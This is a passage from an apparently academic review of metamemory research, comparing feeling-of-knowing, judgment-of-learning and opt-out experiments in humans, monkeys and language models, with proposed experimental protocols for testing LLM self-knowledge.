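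Repeating the recognition test with the options in different orders only corrects for a model's preference for a position, such as option A or option D. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* put the correct answer in each position equally often for this reason. But a model that prefers an answer for its content, without knowing whether it is correct, will choose it in every position, whether the answer is wrong or happens to be right.

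### When recognition is too easy

Suppose instead that the model recognized 297 of the 300 answers. With only three failures, gamma depends almost entirely on how the model judged those three. If it said "no" to 140 questions, gamma would be 0.39 if they included two of the three failures, but −0.28 if they included only one. If it recognized all 300 answers, there would be no pairs to compare and gamma would be undefined.

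In a related kind of experiment, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell where items had come from, and related their confidence to their accuracy. For items with an internal, "imagined" source, most models were right on all or nearly all trials, so gamma could not be calculated. Recognition at the chance level of 25 percent would also be a problem, because all the correct choices may be guesses, which no judgment about memory could predict.

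GPT-4o scored 93.9 percent in the study by Zhong and colleagues, which would leave about 18 errors in a test of 300 questions. The score was so high partly because the wrong lists, which contained random authors from the same field, were easy to reject. Recall of a paper's authors counted as a failure if fewer than half the names on the real and generated lists combined appeared on both. A model that named the first of four authors and invented the other three would therefore fail the recall test, but could still identify the right list from the first name alone. A feeling-of-knowing experiment should avoid this problem by using questions with one-part answers.

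Zhong and colleagues also tried two harder versions. In one, each wrong list was the real list with one name replaced by someone from the same field, and GPT-4o still recognized 91.5 percent of the real lists. In the other, each wrong list kept the first author and replaced a co-author with someone who had written other papers with the first author. For papers with a single author, the wrong options were three of that author's collaborators. Recognition fell to 76.9 percent, which would mean about 69 errors in 300 questions, nearly four times as many as in the original version.

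Even these lists may contain a clue. If each wrong list changes a different name, the real list is the one made of the names that most of the options share. A model could find it by comparing the options, without knowing anything about the paper. That might explain why the first kind of replacement barely lowered the score. Testing the model on the options alone would show whether it can find the real list this way.

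For ordinary questions, the best wrong options are probably real answers to similar questions, such as other albums by the same band or other companies that make buses. Language models can write many of these, and *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* used Claude Opus 4 to turn a set of short-answer questions into multiple-choice ones. The difficulty of the options should vary as little as possible between questions, because the model can't predict it when making the judgment. Telling the model in step 3 what kind of options to expect would also help.

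The test needs a fixed rule on whether to include the model's own most common wrong answer among the answer choices. Including it makes the test harder, since Sok and colleagues found that a model tends to prefer its own wrong start to the correct one. It also makes the test more like the situations in which a user would want a warning. If the model gave no answer to a question, the experimenter could use another model's common mistake.

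### Familiar names and the decision to answer

A good score would not show what the judgments depend on. They may depend on how familiar the question is, and there is evidence that familiarity affects models as well as people.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, an open model from 2024. They asked it for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they searched the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into many patterns, most of them inactive at any moment.

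Some patterns were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, the "known" pattern responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" pattern responded to "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

To find out whether these patterns affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them while asking the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smaller model decline nearly every question, while strengthening the "known" pattern slightly reduced refusals. In one case, the model had declined a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" pattern. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

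They also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the "known" pattern pushed it slightly further toward "yes", and strengthening the "unknown" pattern pushed its answers about known names toward "no". This is the closest result to a manipulated metamemory judgment, but the question was about knowing a name, not recognizing an answer.

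The same intervention also affected recall. When the "unknown" pattern was strong, the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a name attended less to that name. Changing the pattern therefore changes both the judgment and the memory being judged, so an experimenter who used this intervention in a feeling-of-knowing test would have to repeat the recall and recognition tests with the same intervention in place.

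Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In their account, activity that leads the model to decline is on by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name reduces it. The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin and declined when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers switched on the activity associated with known answers, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

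In their most useful example, the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave the title of a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known" activity was present, and when the researchers suppressed it strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This resembles Koriat's question about Yale, where a familiar name led people to expect an answer they did not have.

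The evidence is limited to a few examples, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Switching on the activity for unfamiliar names did not by itself make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. No one tested whether the model could recognize one of Karpathy's real papers, so it may have failed to recall a title it had stored.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) offers a possible reason why familiarity misleads people. It describes memories as having keys, which a search uses to find them, and values, which hold their content. A familiar question may match the stored keys more strongly without being any more likely to match the correct one. Attention in a language model also matches keys and retrieves values, and Ferrando and colleagues suspect that their patterns act on the keys. The comparison is suggestive, but no experiment has tested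 it with feelings of knowing.

Familiarity may not be the only signal available. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another pattern that was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its strength just before the model answered separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

### Testing what the judgment depends on

Three additions to the protocol would help distinguish between the explanations psychologists have proposed for people. The table gives the result each explanation predicts for questions whose answers the model fails to recall.

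| Test | Judgment follows familiarity | Judgment follows how much comes to mind | Judgment detects the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the subject beforehand | More "yes" | More "yes" only if more candidates come to mind | No change |
| Ask about an invented name | "No" | "Yes" if the question suggests candidates | "No" |
| Ask a misleading question | "Yes" if the subject is familiar | "Yes" | "Yes" only if the correct answer is stored |

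An experimenter could prime a question by having the model rate how common its words are, as Reder did with people, or read a short passage that mentions the subject several times without giving the answer. The experimenter would then ask for the judgment in the same conversation. A passage about a different subject would serve as the control. The experimenter can ask the same question with and without priming in separate conversations.

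If priming raises the probability of "yes" but does not improve recall or recognition after the same passage, the judgment responds to familiarity. If priming has no effect, the conclusion is less clear, because a model can look back at the passage and may discount it, while a person may find a word familiar without remembering why. A closer equivalent to human priming would be to fine-tune an open model on sentences that mention obscure names but reveal nothing about them. A second copy, fine-tuned on other names, would show how much of any change came from fine-tuning itself.

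No one can recognize the birthplace of a player who does not exist, so every "yes" to a question about an invented player is a false alarm. The invented names need to look real, or the model may reject them for their spelling. The experimenter should also score these questions separately, because adding 100 of them to the worked example, with a correct "no" to each, would raise gamma from 0.48 to 0.74 without any improvement in the model's judgments on questions about real players.

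Questions about invented names also can't show whether a model is judging by familiarity or by detecting a stored answer, since both predict that it will say "no". Separating the two requires a familiar subject with an answer the model has never learned, such as a detail about a famous city that first appeared in print after the model's training ended. The question should not mention a recent date, which would reveal that the answer is new. Recognition should then be close to the rate when the model sees the options without the question.

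Koriat sorted questions by other students' answers. An experimenter could instead sort them by the answers of several other models, using a recall prompt that allows "I don't know". Two groups of questions should draw about the same number of answers, mostly correct in one group and mostly wrong in the other, the misleading questions. The test then uses the questions from each group whose answers the model under study could not recall.

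If the model's judgments depend on how much information it retrieves, it should answer "yes" about equally often for both groups of questions but recognize fewer correct answers in the misleading group. Gamma should also be lower for that group, as it was for Koriat's students. The recognition test has to include the popular wrong answer among its options, because otherwise the misleading questions can't mislead the model at that stage.

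All these comparisons should use subjects of similar prominence. In the original version of Zhong and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's recognition, corrected for guessing, rose from 79 percent for papers with at most two citations to 100 percent for the most cited. A model could therefore predict its recognition fairly well from a paper's fame alone, and it may have the information to do so. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, internal activity just before the answer predicted 62 percent of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13 percent for the title alone. Computing gamma separately for obscure and famous subjects would show how much of the sensitivity remains when the model can no longer rely on fame.

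## Judgments of learning in people and in models

Judgments of learning (JOLs) come earlier than feelings of knowing, before the subject takes any memory test. In the typical experiment (Koriat, 1997), people study a list of word pairs, such as "ocean–tree". After each pair, they predict how likely they are to recall the second word when later shown the first. They are tested after studying the whole list, and their predictions are usually moderately accurate.

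Dunlosky and Nelson (1994), in *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning ... Depend on When the JOLs Occur?*, had 36 students study 60 pairs of unrelated nouns for ten seconds each. The students pictured the two objects interacting for half of the pairs and repeated the words aloud for the other half. The experimenters then showed the first word of a pair, such as "ocean–", and asked how confident the student was, from 0 to 100 percent, of recalling the second word in about ten minutes. The students judged half of the pairs immediately after studying them and the rest at least 30 seconds later.

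They later recalled 59 percent of the pairs they had pictured and 25 percent of those they had repeated. The delayed judgments reflected this advantage. In earlier experiments, people who judged immediately after study had not noticed it. A student who judges too early may therefore see no reason to prefer the better way of studying.

### Why waiting helps

Nelson and Dunlosky first reported in 1991 that people judge their learning more accurately after a delay. The average gamma between judgment and recall was 0.38 when people judged each pair immediately after studying it and 0.90 when they waited several minutes.

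*Judgments of Learning at Delays* replicated the effect but raised a doubt about it. People who judge immediately tend to use the middle of the scale, while more than half of delayed judgments fall at its ends. Gamma excludes ties, so this shift could raise it even if people had learned nothing more about their memories. But the shift seems too weak to explain the whole effect. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, rounding judgments with a gamma of 0.38 to "yes" or "no" at the midpoint would raise gamma only to about 0.51.

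Dunlosky and Nelson's explanation is that the second word is still in short-term memory immediately after study, so almost every pair seems well learned. After a delay, people have to retrieve it from long-term memory, as they will on the test. *Enhanced metamemory at delays* (1997) supports this. Judgments were more accurate after 2.5 to 30 seconds of distraction than immediately after study, and more accurate still after a delay of four or five minutes. *When Memory and Metamemory Align* (Hughes and Thomas, 2022) also attributes the effect to cues retrieved from long-term memory.

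The experimenter has to show the first word alone because someone who sees "ocean–tree" again has no need to retrieve "tree", however long the delay. Dunlosky and Nelson found in 1992 that waiting improved predictions of recall only when people saw the first word without the second.

### An illusion of learning

Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, investigated a related problem. People can see the answer when they judge a pair during study, but they have to produce it on the test, and some answers seem obvious only after one has seen them.

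Koriat and Bjork found that people were overconfident about remembering word pairs in which the second word suggests the first more strongly than the first suggests the second. In "cat–kitten", for example, the words are so closely related that the pair looks easy to remember. But "cat" is more likely to bring "dog" to mind than "kitten", so seeing "cat" on the test may help people recall "kitten" less than they expected while studying.

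The way material is displayed can also mislead people. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* lists font size among the cues that affect judgments of learning but have little or no effect on memory.

### When the judgment changes the memory

When people see "ocean–" after a delay and judge whether they will remember its partner, they usually try to recall "tree", and successful recall strengthens a memory. Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, therefore suggested that delayed judgments are partly self-fulfilling. People give high ratings to the words they retrieve, and retrieving those words makes them easier to recall on the test. Words they fail to retrieve get low ratings and no practice.

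If so, delayed judgments should raise recall overall. Recall rose from 39 to 46 percent in Dunlosky and Nelson's experiment, but two of their earlier studies found no gain. The practice probably contributes to the accuracy of delayed judgments, but it is unclear how much.

Psychologists call any effect of a judgment on the thing judged *reactivity*. The review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that most studies found better memory after judgments of learning, while some found no change and one found worse memory. In the study that found worse memory, judging impaired memory for unrelated pairs only when the list also contained related ones. The researchers suggested that judging makes people notice which pairs are hard and concentrate on the easy ones. *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?* found a similar pattern in 340 people. Judging roughly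 halved their odds of recalling an unrelated pair but had no clear effect on related pairs.

The effect can also spread to material that people have not judged. In *The Forward Effect of Delayed Judgments of Learning Is Influenced by Difficulty*, people who made delayed judgments on two lists recalled 68 percent of a third list, compared with 52 percent for those who restudied the first two lists instead. To measure how well people would have remembered without judging, experimenters therefore need a group that makes no judgments.

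### Two ways for a model to study

A language model can study material either as text in its context window, which stays available until someone removes it, or through training that changes its weights.

People forget between the judgment and the test, but a model with fixed weights forgets nothing between conversations. For the model, "Will you be able to answer this later?" therefore has the same correct reply as "Can you answer this now?", and a judgment of learning becomes an answerability judgment. The two differ only if something changes before the test, such as the text in the context window or the weights.

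No published study appears to have asked a model to predict its own later recall of material it has just studied. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* uses word pairs, but asks the model whether it invented the second word or was given it. The model completes the whole first experiment in a single reply, so there is no interval between study and test.

### A protocol for text in the context window

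The simplest version removes the text before the test:

1. Choose 1,000 factual questions, some of which the model can answer without help. Add 200 questions about invented people and places.
2. Show the model a question and its answer in a new conversation. Explain that this text will be deleted, and that the model will later see the question alone in a new conversation. Ask whether it will answer correctly, and record the probability of "yes".
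3. Ask for the same prediction in another new conversation, showing the question without its answer.
4. Test the model on the question alone, 20 times, each in a new conversation.

Reading the answer in step 2 doesn't change the model's weights, so success in step 4 depends on what the model knew beforehand. A model that predicts it will remember everything it has just read is wrong about how its memory works. The invented facts would reveal this mistake, because the model can't answer questions about them once the text is gone.

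The comparison between steps 2 and 3 tests for Koriat and Bjork's illusion. If seeing the answer makes it look obvious, the model should predict success more often in step 2, and its predictions should have a lower AUROC. But seeing the answer might also raise the AUROC, because a model that would have answered "Oslo" could use the "Helsinki" in the text to correctly predict failure.

If the text stays in the context window, the model is being tested on finding things in a long document. An experimenter could present several hundred word pairs, many with similar first words, and add unrelated text until the model makes enough errors for its judgments to be scored. The experimenter can copy the conversation at any point, then ask for a judgment in one copy and give the test in another. To compare immediate and delayed judgments, the experimenter would ask for one in a copy that ends just after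 the pair and the other in a copy that ends after the whole list.

Copying also makes reactivity easy to measure. In a third copy, the experimenter leaves the judgment in the conversation before giving the test. Reactivity is the difference in recall between the copies with and without the judgment. If the model's reasoning repeated "ocean–tree", the pair appears twice in the window, which may make it easier to find.

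### Models that predicted human memory

Huff and Ulakci (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, asked both people and models to make this kind of judgment. They used 45 sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each came after a sentence that either fit it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or did not ("Bill likes to play golf").

The 78 people in the experiment each studied 22 pairs of sentences and rated the memorability of the second sentence from 1 to 10. They then saw 44 of the misleading sentences, half of them new, and said which ones they had seen before. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o rated the same sentences 100 times each in both contexts. Huff and Ulakci gave the models no memory test and scored the models' ratings by how well those ratings predicted what the people would recognize.

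People's ratings predicted their own recognition in both contexts, while none of the models' ratings did so reliably. The table shows how strongly each set of ratings predicted recognition, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Source of ratings | Fitting context | Unfitting context |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.013 (−0.147 to 0.172) | 0.044 (−0.087 to 0.175) |
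| GPT-4-turbo | 0.026 (−0.143 to 0.194) | 0.016 (−0.108 to 0.139) |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

Huff and Ulakci conclude that predicting memory item by item is "a uniquely human ability", but their data don't establish even that people predicted better than the models. Every interval for a model includes the value for people in the same context, so the experiment was too imprecise to show a difference.

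The comparison also favored the people, because they were predicting their own memory. Someone who had been distracted during one sentence could give that sentence a low rating, but a model had no information about any individual reader. A fairer test would compare the models with people predicting *someone else's* recognition. The prompt's wording is another problem, because the question was how memorable a sentence was, with no mention of a later test. *Predicting the memorability of scene pictures* (Navarro Baez, 2024) distinguishes judgments of how memorable something is in general from judgments of learning, which concern one's own memory.

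These three models are also old, but newer results on human memory are similar when models receive no special training. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models given only instructions or a few examples made predictions almost unrelated to how memorable people find individual words. After the models were fine-tuned on human data, their predictions explained 53 to 59 percent of the variation, compared with 28 percent for a combination of word frequency, number of meanings and number of synonyms. So models can learn to predict human memory through fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish whether they can predict their own.

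### Knowing where the diary ends

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, studied memory in the weights by inventing between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight numbered diary entries. They fine-tuned models on the entries as separate documents. For 90 percent of the diarists, the training data also included a request to recall all of that person's entries in order, with the correct reply. They then tested the models by making the same request about diarists from the remaining 10 percent.

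The models came from three older families, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, and had between 7 million and about 3 billion weights. A reply counted as correct only if it contained every entry, without mistakes, and nothing else. Small models tended to produce a random number of entries, but larger ones trained on enough diarists usually stopped at the right place. OPT with 125 million weights gave a correct reply for 92 percent of the test diarists after training on 32,000. The figure was 22 percent for Pythia with 70 million weights and 13 percent for the smallest Flan-T5.

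Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know about each diarist. One could object that stopping is just part of reciting. People who recite the alphabet stop at Z without judging how many letters they remember.

But the diary task requires more than that, because no training document marked the last entry for the people in the test. To stop after Tom's third entry, a model has to respond in some way to the absence of a fourth. The researchers also trained models on documents that each contained all of one person's entries, so the text showed where to stop. Performance improved in every case, and the Flan-T5 models became almost perfect. Since they could memorize the text, their difficulty with separate entries came from combining the documents and finding the end.

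The larger models thus have some information about how much they have stored, and it controls when they stop. The experiment doesn't test whether they can use it for anything else, because no one asked them for a judgment. In a follow-up, researchers could ask a model in one conversation how many of Tom's entries it can recall, and in another to recite them. Cases where recall goes wrong would be the most informative. If a model recites five entries when Tom wrote three, a prediction of "five" would show that it can anticipate its own behavior, while "three" would show that it has information about Tom's diary that it fails to use when reciting.

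### Learning facts without updating the judgments

Fu and colleagues did ask for judgments after training. Fine-tuning on factual questions raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered the AUROC of answerability judgments in six. The decline was large in Qwen2.5-3B and small in the other five, between 0.016 and 0.042. An AUROC measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.016, so chance could account for some of the small declines.

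A second set of runs by Fu and colleagues makes the pattern more convincing. The AUROC fell in five of six Qwen2.5 models, and the 14-billion-weight version was again the exception. The AUROC dropped from 0.735 to 0.592 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.646 to nearly chance for Llama 3.1 8B.

The errors went in both directions. In the original runs, Qwen2.5-7B came to underestimate itself more. Of the questions it answered correctly, the share it had judged itself unable to answer rose from 20 to 39 percent. Qwen2.5-32B became more overconfident. Of the questions it got wrong, the share it had judged itself able to answer rose from 62 to 73 percent.

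In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on those questions and 1,000 new ones. The training questions are the closest published equivalent to the items people study in a human learning experiment.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, studied | AUROC, studied | Accuracy, new | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0% | 0.702 | 67.2% | 0.688 |
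| After ordinary fine-tuning | 87.4% | 0.458 | 54.6% | 0.519 |
| After their own method | 96.1% | 0.817 | 69.2% | 0.809 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could answer most of what it had studied, but its judgments no longer separated those answers from its errors. How much the judgments worsen depends on the details of training. Three further runs with slightly different settings gave AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.64 on new questions, below the original 0.688 but well above 0.519.

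Fu and colleagues also offer a possible reason the judgments fall behind. They garbled the subject of a question, then restored the model's normal internal activity one layer at a time to see when its judgment recovered. It recovered most about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier research on other models placed factual recall about one-third of the way through. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgments mainly changed the late ones. Training on facts may therefore change what the later layers receive without training them to process it. Fu and colleagues caution that the locations depend on the prompt and on how they intervened.

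The researchers' own method for repairing the judgments has three stages. In the first, the model answers each question itself, and training corrects only the part it got wrong. If it names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, they train it on its own sentence with only the name changed to "Jane Austen". In the second stage, they take copies of the model saved at different points in the first, and train the judgments on what each copy could answer. In the third, they reward the model for reasoning, making a judgment, and then either answering or explaining why it can't.

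The second stage brought most of the improvement, raising the AUROC on studied questions from 0.575 to 0.803. The right reply to the same question can be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so a model can't learn it from the question's wording alone.

These repairs become less effective as the model is trained on new material. Fu and colleagues trained a model on three successive batches of questions. When they trained its judgments only after the first batch, the AUROC of those judgments on new questions fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third batch. By then, the model judged itself able to answer 75 percent of the questions it got wrong, up from 46 percent. Repeating the judgment training after each batch kept the AUROC at about 0.80. However, two versions of Llama 2 stayed at chance even after judgment training.

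**Reasoning and correctness.** The mathematics experiment described earlier scored judgments against the model's own final verdict, not against correctness. Fu and colleagues also used 440 problems to test how well the judgments of a version with judgment training predicted whether its solutions were correct. The AUROC was 0.60 from the question alone, 0.74 with three-quarters of the reasoning visible and 0.91 with all of it. Reasoning thus made the judgments more accurate as well as firmer. More than half of the gain came with the last quarter of the reasoning, when the model could see its finished solution and was in effect giving retrospective confidence.

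### Invented facts and familiar questions

Park and colleagues tested whether training on judgments about one set of facts carries over to facts a model has just learned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of the questions and answers in FictionalQA, a collection of questions about invented events. They then trained the model's judgments on ordinary trivia, using the method described earlier, and never asked it during training whether it knew anything about the fictional events.

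| Qwen2.5-1.5B on FictionalQA | Accuracy | d′ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% |
| After learning the fictional facts | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% |
| After judgment training on trivia | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% |

Learning the facts left d′ almost unchanged, which fits the results of Fu and colleagues. Judgment training on other questions then raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.65. Two alternative training methods failed at this stage because the model forgot nearly all the fictional facts before its judgments improved.

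The experiment rules out familiarity from pretraining, but not from fine-tuning, as an explanation for the model's predictions. Park and colleagues argue that the model must be using its new knowledge, because events that no one has heard of can't seem familiar. But the model was trained on half of the questions, with their answers, for ten rounds, and it answered about half of all the questions correctly. If those are mostly the same questions, a model could predict its successes just by replying "yes" to questions whose wording it had seen before, without any information about whether the answer was stored.

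A second weakness is that the d′ of 0.65 is very uncertain, because it rests on only a few "yes" replies. In the agreement column, the trained model scored 48.97 percent, and a model that replied "no" to every question would have scored 48.91 percent. With a d′ of 0.65, the two figures can be this close only if the trained model almost never replied "yes". The published numbers fit a hit rate of about 0.13 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent, or roughly seven "yes" replies in 10,000 questions. Using the probability of "yes" on every question, as Park and colleagues did for ordinary trivia, would give a much better estimate.

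Fu and colleagues found direct evidence that cues like familiarity can influence a model's judgments even after training. They put short pieces of text that did not contain the correct answer in front of 1,460 trivia questions and recorded how their trained Qwen2.5-7B judged itself.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
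| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences about the subject raised the judgments most, although they slightly lowered accuracy. Unrelated words made the model much less confident but no less accurate. In another test, Fu and colleagues used 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. Its average J was 0.413 on the questions where its wrong answers varied most, and 0.808 on those where it nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

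Koriat's students were similarly confident when a wrong answer came to mind, but conflict among other students' wrong answers did not affect their confidence. Fu and colleagues did not run these tests on the model before judgment training, so the training may have created this sensitivity to cues, or the model may already have had it.

### A protocol for training that changes the weights

To separate familiarity from stored knowledge, the model has to meet every question equally often, with and without an answer to learn. A judgment of learning also needs an interval in which the model can forget. Further training can provide one:

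1. Invent 2,000 people, towns and companies, and write one question about each. Check that the model can't already answer them.
2. Fine-tune an open model on a list of all the questions without answers. For half of the subjects, add a statement that contains the answer. For the other half, add a statement of similar length that gives some other fact about the subject. Repeat some subjects more often than others, in the same way for both halves.
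3. Ask each question 20 times in new conversations. In another new conversation, explain that the model will receive further training on unrelated texts, and ask whether it will be able to answer the question afterward.
4. Train the model on the unrelated texts until it has forgotten a fair number of the answers, then test it again.
5. Repeat the experiment with a second copy of the model, swapping which subjects get the answer.

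Both halves should be equally familiar to the model after step 2, because it has seen the questions and names in each equally often. If it predicts success equally often for both, its judgments follow familiarity. If it predicts success more often for the questions whose answers it has learned, familiarity with the wording can't be the reason. The swap in step 5 rules out the explanation that one set of questions is easier.

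The experimenter has to keep the conversations from step 3 out of the further training, so that the judgments can't affect the test in step 4.

The test in step 3 shows what the model can answer before the interval, so the experimenter can check whether its predictions add anything to that result. A model that only reports what it can answer now will partly predict the later results, because it will probably still miss the questions it misses now. The better test uses only the questions it answered correctly all 20 times in step 3. If its predictions separate the answers it later keeps from those it loses, they contain information about how well it has learned each fact. How often each fact was repeated in training may explain some of this, so the experimenter should also compare predictions among facts that the model saw equally often.

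## Tests in which the subject may decline or delegate

In the experiments described so far, people and models reported their judgments in words, numbers or the probability of "yes". Animals can't make such reports, so researchers let them choose between taking a memory test, which earns a good reward if they respond correctly, and skipping it for a smaller but certain reward. An animal that can tell when it has forgotten should skip the tests it would fail. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* suggests that skipping may serve the same function as a person saying "I do not remember."

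Unlike animals, language models can easily talk about their confidence, but a convincing report may only imitate their training text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts the animal tests for models.

### Hampton's experiment with monkeys

*Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* (Shea and Heyes, 2009) describes the best-known animal experiment, which Hampton published in 2001. A rhesus monkey saw one of four pictures on a touchscreen, from a set that changed every day. The screen then went blank for 12.5 to 200 seconds, after which two symbols usually appeared. If the monkey touched one, all four pictures appeared, and it earned a peanut by touching the picture it had seen. If it touched the other, it skipped the test and received an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less. On about a third of the trials, only the symbol for taking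 the test appeared, so the monkey could not decline.

The monkey skipped more tests after longer delays. This alone shows little about its memory, because it could have learned that it tends to fail tests after a long wait. Hampton needed the forced trials to rule out this explanation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after 100 seconds the monkey remembers half of the pictures. On forced tests, it gets those right and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest, so it scores 62.5 percent. If it skips half of the tests just because 100 seconds is a long time, the tests it takes contain the same mixture of remembered and forgotten pictures, and it again scores 62.5 percent. If it skips the tests on which it has forgotten the picture, it scores 100 percent on the tests it takes.

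Hampton found that accuracy fell with longer delays on forced tests but stayed high on chosen tests. The length of the delay therefore can't fully explain the monkeys' choices. On other trials, Hampton showed no picture before the delay, and the monkeys skipped the great majority of those tests.

The comparison across delays came from a single monkey, and Shea and Heyes wanted it replicated in more monkeys. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2025) reviews later experiments in which other rhesus monkeys also tended to skip tests after long delays or when they had seen no picture.

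### Declining a test without examining one's memory

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, lists three ways an animal could skip the right tests without any introspection:

- It may respond to something observable that makes a test difficult, such as two very similar pictures.
- It may respond to its own behavior. Monkeys often look back and forth between the options when they don't know the answer, and could learn to skip a test whenever they do so.
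- Its possible responses may compete. If no answer attracts it strongly, it becomes more likely to do whatever else is available, including skipping the test.

At least three explanations could account for the first published result, from 1995. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. It could also press a third paddle to exchange the tone for an easy one, and it mostly did so when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. The dolphin may have learned that tones in that range rarely earned a reward. It also hesitated on those tones, and could have used its hesitation as a cue to press the third paddle. Or, because all three paddles were available at once, it may have pressed the third simply because neither of the others attracted it much.

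Hampton designed his own experiment to avoid these problems. The pictures changed daily, so the monkeys couldn't learn to avoid particular ones. They also chose whether to take the test before it appeared, when they had no options to hesitate over and no answer competing with the choice to skip. By elimination, Hampton tentatively considers introspection the most likely explanation.

Not everyone agrees that metamemory is needed to explain Hampton's results. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes a simple mathematical model that Smith and colleagues published in 2008, and Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, apply it to Hampton's results. In this model, the monkey's memory of a picture fades with time, while its tendency to skip the test stays constant because skipping has always earned food. The stronger of the two determines what the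 monkey does on each trial. This would produce both of Hampton's main findings, that monkeys skipped more often after long delays and were more accurate on tests they chose to take.

Even in this model, though, the choice depends on how strong the memory is. The critics question whether the monkey needs a separate representation of its memory, since the strength of the memory might drive the choice directly. Either way, its choices carry information about what it remembers.

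### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's Delegate Game gives a language model a similar choice. The model can answer each question or pass it to a fictional teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt begins with 50 other questions and marks which ones the teammate got right, to show how good the teammate is.

Ackerman reports results for 17 models from six companies, released between February 2024 and August 2025. They include Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, all now more than a year old. The questions came from two existing sets, GPQA and SimpleQA, and Ackerman made a second version of each in the other format:

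| | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA (447 questions) | GPSA |
| Obscure facts | SimpleMC | SimpleQA (500 questions) |

Before the game, each model answered every question in a baseline test, which serves the same purpose as Hampton's forced trials. The baseline test is more informative, because the experimenter can compare each choice in the game with the model's result on the same question, but can't tell whether a monkey would have passed a test it skipped. The comparison is inexact, since nearly 30 percent of the answers that models gave in the game differed from their baseline answers.

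The main measure was the correlation between getting a question right in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game. A perfect score would be 1. Because a model might simply recognize difficult questions, Ackerman used a partial correlation, which removes what other variables can predict. These variables were the topic, the question's length, its share of non-letter characters, and either the type of answer or how difficult people had rated the question. For models that provide token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

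Many models still showed a statistically significant correlation, but few did on all four sets, and the highest correlation overall was 0.3. Newer models tended to do better.

The correlation may be low partly because the models' confidence predicted correctness poorly. The probability of the chosen answer in the baseline test separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75, so a model could follow its confidence exactly and still choose to answer many questions it would get wrong. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with the entropy of the baseline answers, which is high when a model is unsure. On the multiple-choice sets, this partial correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. This is good evidence that the choices reflect the model's own uncertainty, but it doesn't directly show that the uncertainty causes them. Kumaran and colleagues obtained direct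 evidence of cause by altering a model's activity.

Visible features of the questions were often at least as good as confidence at predicting whether a model would delegate, and models sometimes used these features badly. Several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. Across all models and question sets, nearly 30 percent of the features that predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy in the baseline test.

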